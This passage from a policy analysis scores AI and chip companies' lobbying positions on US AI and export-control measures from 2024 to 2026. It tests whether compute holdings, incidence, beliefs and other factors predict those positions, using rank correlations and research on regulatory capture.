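### Coding the positions

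A company scores +1 if it asked for a measure to pass, stay in force or go further, even with amendments. It scores −1 if it asked officials to drop the measure or objected to its main limit, and 0 if its position was mixed or unknown. Only its position while the measure was pending counts, so OpenAI's later praise for SB 53 doesn't cancel its lobbying against the bill.

The letters show the type of source behind the best evidence for each position: D for a document or statement from the company, N for a named official, and U for unnamed sources or a press report that names no source. A question mark means a reasonable person could choose another score. The last column covers general calls to slow frontier development as well as specific proposals. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is missing because no company has a known position on it.

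| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Diffusion Rule (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | GAIN AI Act (2025) | Three chip bills (2026) | Slowing the frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −1 D | −1 D? | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 N? |
| Microsoft | −1 D | −1 D | 0 | +1 N | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | −1 D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 N? | −1 N? |
| Amazon | 0 | −1 N | 0 | +1 U? | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | −1 D | +1 D? | −1 D | 0 | +1 U? | +1 D |
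| Anthropic | +1 D? | +1 D | +1 D | +1 U? | +1 N | +1 N |
| Oracle | 0 | −1 D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | +1 N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 N? |
| Nvidia | 0 | −1 D | 0 | −1 D | −1 N | 0 |

Amazon counts as an opponent of the Diffusion Rule because its chief executive urged the administration to reconsider it. Google's score on the same rule is shakier. In March 2025 it asked for "balanced export controls", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), and almost anyone could sign up to that. These are the doubtful scores and the alternatives:

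| Score in doubt | Reason | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047 | Amodei was not certain that the benefits outweighed the costs | 0 |
| Google on the Diffusion Rule | It wanted lighter burdens on American clouds but was vague about the rule itself | 0 |
| OpenAI on the Diffusion Rule | It wanted to keep the tiers but move many countries into the top one | 0 |
| Amazon and Anthropic on the GAIN AI Act | Only unnamed sources reported their support | 0 |
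| OpenAI on the chip bills | A press report of its support followed another of its silence | 0 |
| Meta on the chip bills | Zuckerberg endorsed existing export controls but none of the bills | +1 |
| Google and xAI on slowing the frontier | Hassabis and Musk welcomed a general call, not a rule | 0 |
| Meta on slowing the frontier | Zuckerberg objected to delays before Amodei proposed the waiting period | 0 |

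### Ranking six companies

The rank test uses the six largest model developers and cloud companies with a stake in most of these cases. In order of holdings, they are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, counting rented chips for the last two. The order was the same at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same companies. It is +1 if the company with the most compute is the most supportive, the next is second, and so on down the list. It is −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other. Companies with the same score share the average of the ranks they occupy. With six companies the average rank is 3.5, and the correlation is

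ρ = Σ(x − 3.5)(y − 3.5) / √[Σ(x − 3.5)² × Σ(y − 3.5)²]

where x is a company's rank by compute and y its rank by support, with 6 the highest in both. On the Diffusion Rule, Google, Microsoft and Amazon share rank 2 for support, Meta has rank 4, and OpenAI and Anthropic share 5.5. The sum on top is −13 and the two below are 17.5 and 15, so ρ = −13 / √262.5 ≈ −0.80.

Six companies are a very small sample. Without ties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. With five companies, the correlation would have to be perfect.

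| Measure | All six companies | Doubtful scores changed | Without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.35 |
| Diffusion Rule | −0.80 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| SB 53 | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.71 |
| GAIN AI Act | −0.29 | +0.39 | 0.00 |
| Three chip bills | −0.83 | −0.41 | −0.71 |
| Slowing the frontier | −0.28 | −0.83 | 0.00 |

None of these results is significant. All six in the first column are negative, the opposite of what the simple claim predicts. The six tests are far from independent, because the same companies appear in the same order each time, and Anthropic is always last by compute and always in favour. Six negatives are therefore more likely to come up by chance than the 1 in 64 expected from independent tests. Without Anthropic, the average correlation shrinks from −0.51 to −0.17.

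The −0.83 for the chip bills could not have reached the threshold, because it is the lowest correlation possible when four companies score 0 and two score +1. The chance that the two supporters would also be the two smallest holders is one in 15. On the Diffusion Rule, about one random arrangement in ten would give a correlation at least as strong in either direction. The +0.71 for SB 53 without Anthropic is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI is then the only company with a position.

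Changing the doubtful scores makes the result for the GAIN AI Act positive, because Microsoft is then its only supporter. It also makes the result for slowing the frontier much more negative. So the doubtful scores don't all shift the results in the same direction, though they can easily change the result for a single measure.

A correlation of 0.5 is statistically significant only with about 16 or more companies. The sample can't be expanded to that size, because fewer than 16 companies have ever trained a frontier model or owned enough chips to matter in these disputes.

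### Owned compute and used compute

The ranking also depends on whether rented chips are counted for their owner or for the company renting them. Epoch AI attributes them to the cloud company that owns them, and Voronoi's mid-2024 figure for Microsoft included OpenAI's compute. Microsoft's total is therefore large partly because it includes chips rented to OpenAI.

Ranking companies by the compute their own laboratories use changes the order a lot. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was first, followed by Google, Anthropic and Meta. Epoch AI has no figures for Microsoft's and Amazon's laboratories but presumes they use much less than Google's and Meta's, so they are tied for last here. With this ranking, the correlation for the chip bills changes from −0.83 to +0.63, and for slowing the frontier from −0.28 to +0.75. The correlation for the GAIN AI Act falls from −0.29 to −0.69, because Microsoft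 and Amazon supported it.

The two positive figures give only limited support to the simple claim, because they come mostly from Microsoft and Amazon, which said nothing about either measure and rank at the bottom of the list. Companies that train frontier models had more reason to comment on the measures. The order among the laboratories is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI, 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, overlaps with Anthropic's.

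For the 2026 measures, both rankings are also up to a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have overtaken Amazon or Meta by the autumn.

### Five predictors

The next test compares chip holdings with other predictors, using the 27 cases in which a company took a side, including those of Oracle, xAI and Nvidia. Each of the five predictors has a simple rule and makes no prediction where that rule doesn't apply. Always guessing "support" would be right in 14 of the 27 cases.

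- Size: the four largest holders support restrictions, and everyone else opposes them.
- Selling or buying: companies that sell chips oppose chip restrictions and companies that buy them support them, with no prediction about duties on developers.
- Incidence: companies that stand to gain from a rule support it, those that stand to lose oppose it, and unclear cases get no prediction.
- Release strategy: developers that publish their strongest models oppose duties on developers, and those that keep them closed support such duties. The rule makes no prediction for chip measures or for Microsoft and xAI.
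- Belief: companies whose leaders signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI support restrictions, and other companies get no prediction.

Applying the last rule requires a way to measure belief that doesn't rely on the positions themselves. The 2023 statement predates all six measures. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) names Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among the statement's signatories.

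| Predictor | Right | Wrong | No prediction | Right and wrong without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9 | 18 | 0 | 9 and 12 |
| Selling or buying | 10 | 4 | 13 | 7 and 4 |
| Incidence | 18 | 4 | 5 | 15 and 2 |
| Release strategy | 6 | 4 | 17 | 3 and 4 |
| Belief | 10 | 4 | 13 | 4 and 4 |

Predictions based on the size of chip holdings are less accurate than guessing. They are wrong about Anthropic all six times, about Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI on SB 1047, and about Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI on the Diffusion Rule. They are also wrong about OpenAI on the chip bills, and about Meta, OpenAI and xAI on slowing the frontier. They are most accurate on the GAIN AI Act, where they are right about Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

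Predicting a company's position from whether it sells or buys chips fails only on the Diffusion Rule, which Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle opposed even though they buy chips. Counting companies that rent out chips as sellers corrects all four predictions but makes the ones for Microsoft and Amazon on the GAIN AI Act wrong, for a net gain of two. The cloud companies had something to sell in both cases, but the Diffusion Rule limited their own sales, while the GAIN AI Act limited Nvidia's. Accounting for that difference starts to turn the prediction into one based on incidence, meaning whom the restriction burdens.

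Incidence has the best record. Its four errors are Anthropic and xAI on SB 1047, Anthropic on SB 53, and Meta on slowing the frontier. It makes no prediction for Google or Microsoft on the Diffusion Rule, or for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic on slowing the frontier. Those gaps matter because the popular claim is about these kinds of companies. The predictions come from the text of each rule, but anyone working them out now already knows how the companies reacted and can easily find a gain that explains a company's position. A fair test would need predictions written down before the companies stated their positions.

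Release strategy does not correctly predict Google's and OpenAI's positions on SB 1047, OpenAI's on SB 53, or Meta's on slowing frontier AI development. Excluding Anthropic, it correctly predicts fewer than half of the companies' positions.

Leaders' beliefs correctly predict Anthropic's position every time, but wrongly predict Google's on SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule and OpenAI's on SB 1047 and SB 53. Without Anthropic, they predict no better than chance. All three leaders signed the same one-sentence statement, so signing it can't explain why only one of their companies supported SB 1047. Amodei's belief may be stronger, but the usual evidence for that is his call for more regulation, which is what the belief is supposed to explain.

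Anthropic still asked for export controls when it could easily have dropped the subject. In July 2025, it welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan but called for attention to catastrophic risks and for "strong export controls", in a statement preserved by the American Presidency Project. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described looser export controls as a key part of that plan.

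Who bears the burden of a restriction predicts most companies' positions well. Anthropic is the exception on duties that fall on itself, but the evidence for that exception is thin because it comes from one company. These findings don't fully support either side of the capture debate.

### What research on other industries would predict

Political economists stopped treating industries as blocs some time ago. In *Political Cleavages within Industry*, Kim (2017) found that much of the variation in American tariffs lies within industries rather than between them, which he attributes to product differentiation. If every exporter sells the same thing, all of them gain from a tariff cut and each can leave the lobbying to the others. If their products differ, a firm can lobby for a cut on its own product and keep most of the benefit. Domestic producers are also less threatened by imports that aren't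 close substitutes for their own products.

AI chips and cloud services are quite different, so Kim's theory predicts that companies will lobby separately and disagree, as they did. The theory fits the GAIN AI Act especially well, because Microsoft and Amazon wanted an exemption that suited cloud companies but was of no use to Nvidia.

Macedoni and Weinberger's *Lobbying for Regulations* (2024) comes closest to a large-scale test of whether big firms favour regulation. They evaluated more than 3,000 American lobbying reports by hand, then trained a machine-learning model on them to classify over 30,000 more as supporting or opposing stricter rules. Larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules, and the relationship was stronger in concentrated industries. It held whether they measured size by revenue, employment or market share.

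Their model explains this much as Sacks does, by fixed costs that push weaker firms out of the market. A large firm that survives may gain more from their exit than it spends on compliance. If a rule raises only the cost per unit, neither large nor small firms lobby for it.

On size alone, this is the best evidence for the popular claim, and it seems to contradict the negative correlations above. But Macedoni and Weinberger also found that firms with more physical capital and more debt tended to oppose stricter rules. They argue that a firm benefits from a new rule only if it can adapt, which is harder with expensive equipment that has few other uses. A hyperscaler is both very large and very capital-intensive, so the two findings imply opposite positions for it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute, should find it easier to adapt, though Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments may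 limit its flexibility.

Their model also assumes that a rule applies to every firm selling in a market. State safety laws roughly fit this assumption above their thresholds, but export controls don't, because they close a market to some sellers and buyers.

Research on climate policy resembles the incidence test more closely. In *Climate Exposure Drives Firm Political Behavior*, Baehr, Bare and Heddesheimer (2023) predict that firms facing new regulatory costs will lobby against climate policy, while those with vulnerable property or green products to sell will lobby for it. They measure each firm's exposure from what its managers discuss on earnings calls. The same method could work for AI. If a company told investors about lost sales in China before a chip bill appeared, that would be evidence of its exposure independent of its lobbying on the bill.

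### Capture by weak rules

Companies' self-interest may appear more in opposition to restrictions than in support for them, which has been the main focus of the test so far. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, rather than to heavy rules that protect incumbents. They named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13.

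By this account, Google, Microsoft and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is as good a candidate for capture as anything Anthropic has supported. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if the outcome also harms the public, and most of their experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. But two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

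### What companies do in private

A company may publicly support a bill while privately lobbying senators against it. Lobbying disclosures mostly show how much a company lobbies and hardly ever show which side it takes.

Tanglis and O'Grady of the advocacy group Public Citizen searched five years of federal filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on these subjects in 2025, up from 11% in 2022.

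| Client | Lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Meta | 55 |
| Amazon | 48 |
| Google | 45 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 45 |
| AMD | 43 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 42 |
| Oracle | 30 |
| Nvidia | 28 |

These lobbyists also work on other subjects, and a keyword search misses filings that use vaguer words. Among the five hyperscalers, the rank correlation between chips owned and number of lobbyists is +0.4, so the bigger owners may lobby somewhat more. OpenAI and Anthropic, which took the most positions, aren't among the 31 largest clients. However, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that their spending was rising quickly, and puts fees for AI lobbying at almost $130 million in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) lists both companies among the biggest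 spenders by the first quarter of 2026.

A lobbying filing that mentions the GAIN AI Act would look much the same whether the client supported or opposed the bill. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier cites a late 2024 filing in which Microsoft paid a firm $60,000 to lobby on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and liability for online content. The filing doesn't show which of these subjects mattered most or whom the lobbyists met.

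Evidence from other subjects suggests that companies' public statements can be quite separate from their lobbying. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 9,917 public stances by 836 large companies between 2008 and 2025. Taking stances was only weakly related to lobbying or campaign donations. Companies tended to speak when an issue was in the news, and only 3% of the stances backed a policy by citing the company's interests. But the nine issues, such as abortion, climate change and guns, are far from most companies' core business, while a chip ban directly affects Nvidia's. Company statements about chips probably track lobbying more closely than statements about those issues do, although nobody has measured this.

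Formal comments to regulators are a better record, since companies write them to influence a particular decision. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical comments, though it doesn't rule out influence in meetings.

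If private lobbying differs from public statements, the least reliable scores are probably those for companies that said nothing and those based on enthusiastic statements that required no sacrifice. Amazon, for example, never took a public position on the GAIN AI Act, but its private support for the Act leaked.

### Silence

Half the pairings score 0, which can mean that a company is indifferent, divided, afraid of the White House or leaving the lobbying to a trade association. It can also mean that the company has stated its position somewhere few people have looked. In March 2025, Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* compared the big companies' advice to the White House and noted that Meta had presumably sent some but hadn't publicised it. The government put all the submissions online on 24 April, including Meta's and Amazon's, according to PYMNTS's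 *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka have since analysed the collection in *The People Have Spoken*, using close reading and language processing. Systematic analysis like this could change some of the zeros to nonzero scores.

The rank test works less well when silence is treated as missing information instead of neutrality. On the GAIN AI Act and the chip bills, all six companies that took a side were in favour, so there is no variation in position to correlate with holdings. SB 53 leaves only two companies, and two companies always give a perfect correlation. The correlation is −0.87 for the Diffusion Rule, with five companies, and −0.71 for SB 1047.

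Counting silent companies as failed predictions weakens incidence more than it weakens the competing explanations. The 18 correct predictions cover only companies that took a position. Amazon stood to lose from SB 1047, Google and Meta stood to gain from the GAIN AI Act, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon probably stood to gain from the 2026 chip bills, but none of them took a known position. If these cases count as failures, incidence has at least ten errors instead of four. Knowing who gains or loses from a rule helps a lot in predicting which side a company will take, but much less in predicting whether it will take a side at all.

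### Benefit and motive

Even if incidence predicted every company's position, that would not show that companies acted for the money. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule matching what a group wanted does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. Similarly, a position that matches a company's interests does not by itself prove that the company took it for that reason. OpenAI, for example, stood to gain from the Diffusion Rule's tiers and may also have wanted them for national security reasons.

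It is a little safer to infer that a company isn't seeking profit from a rule when the rule would cost it money. Likelier explanations for its support include belief, reputation, or a hope of heading off a harsher law. The three cases of this kind are Anthropic on SB 1047, Anthropic on SB 53, and Musk on SB 1047. Even these cases don't isolate belief, because the cost to Anthropic was small and a reputation for caution is worth something to a company that sells to banks and governments.

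Anthropic's support for chip controls doesn't show whether it is acting on its beliefs or its interests, because both predict that support. The most useful future evidence would be Anthropic's position on a restriction that is expensive for it and has a realistic chance of becoming law, or opposition from Google or Microsoft to a safety measure that clearly helps them.
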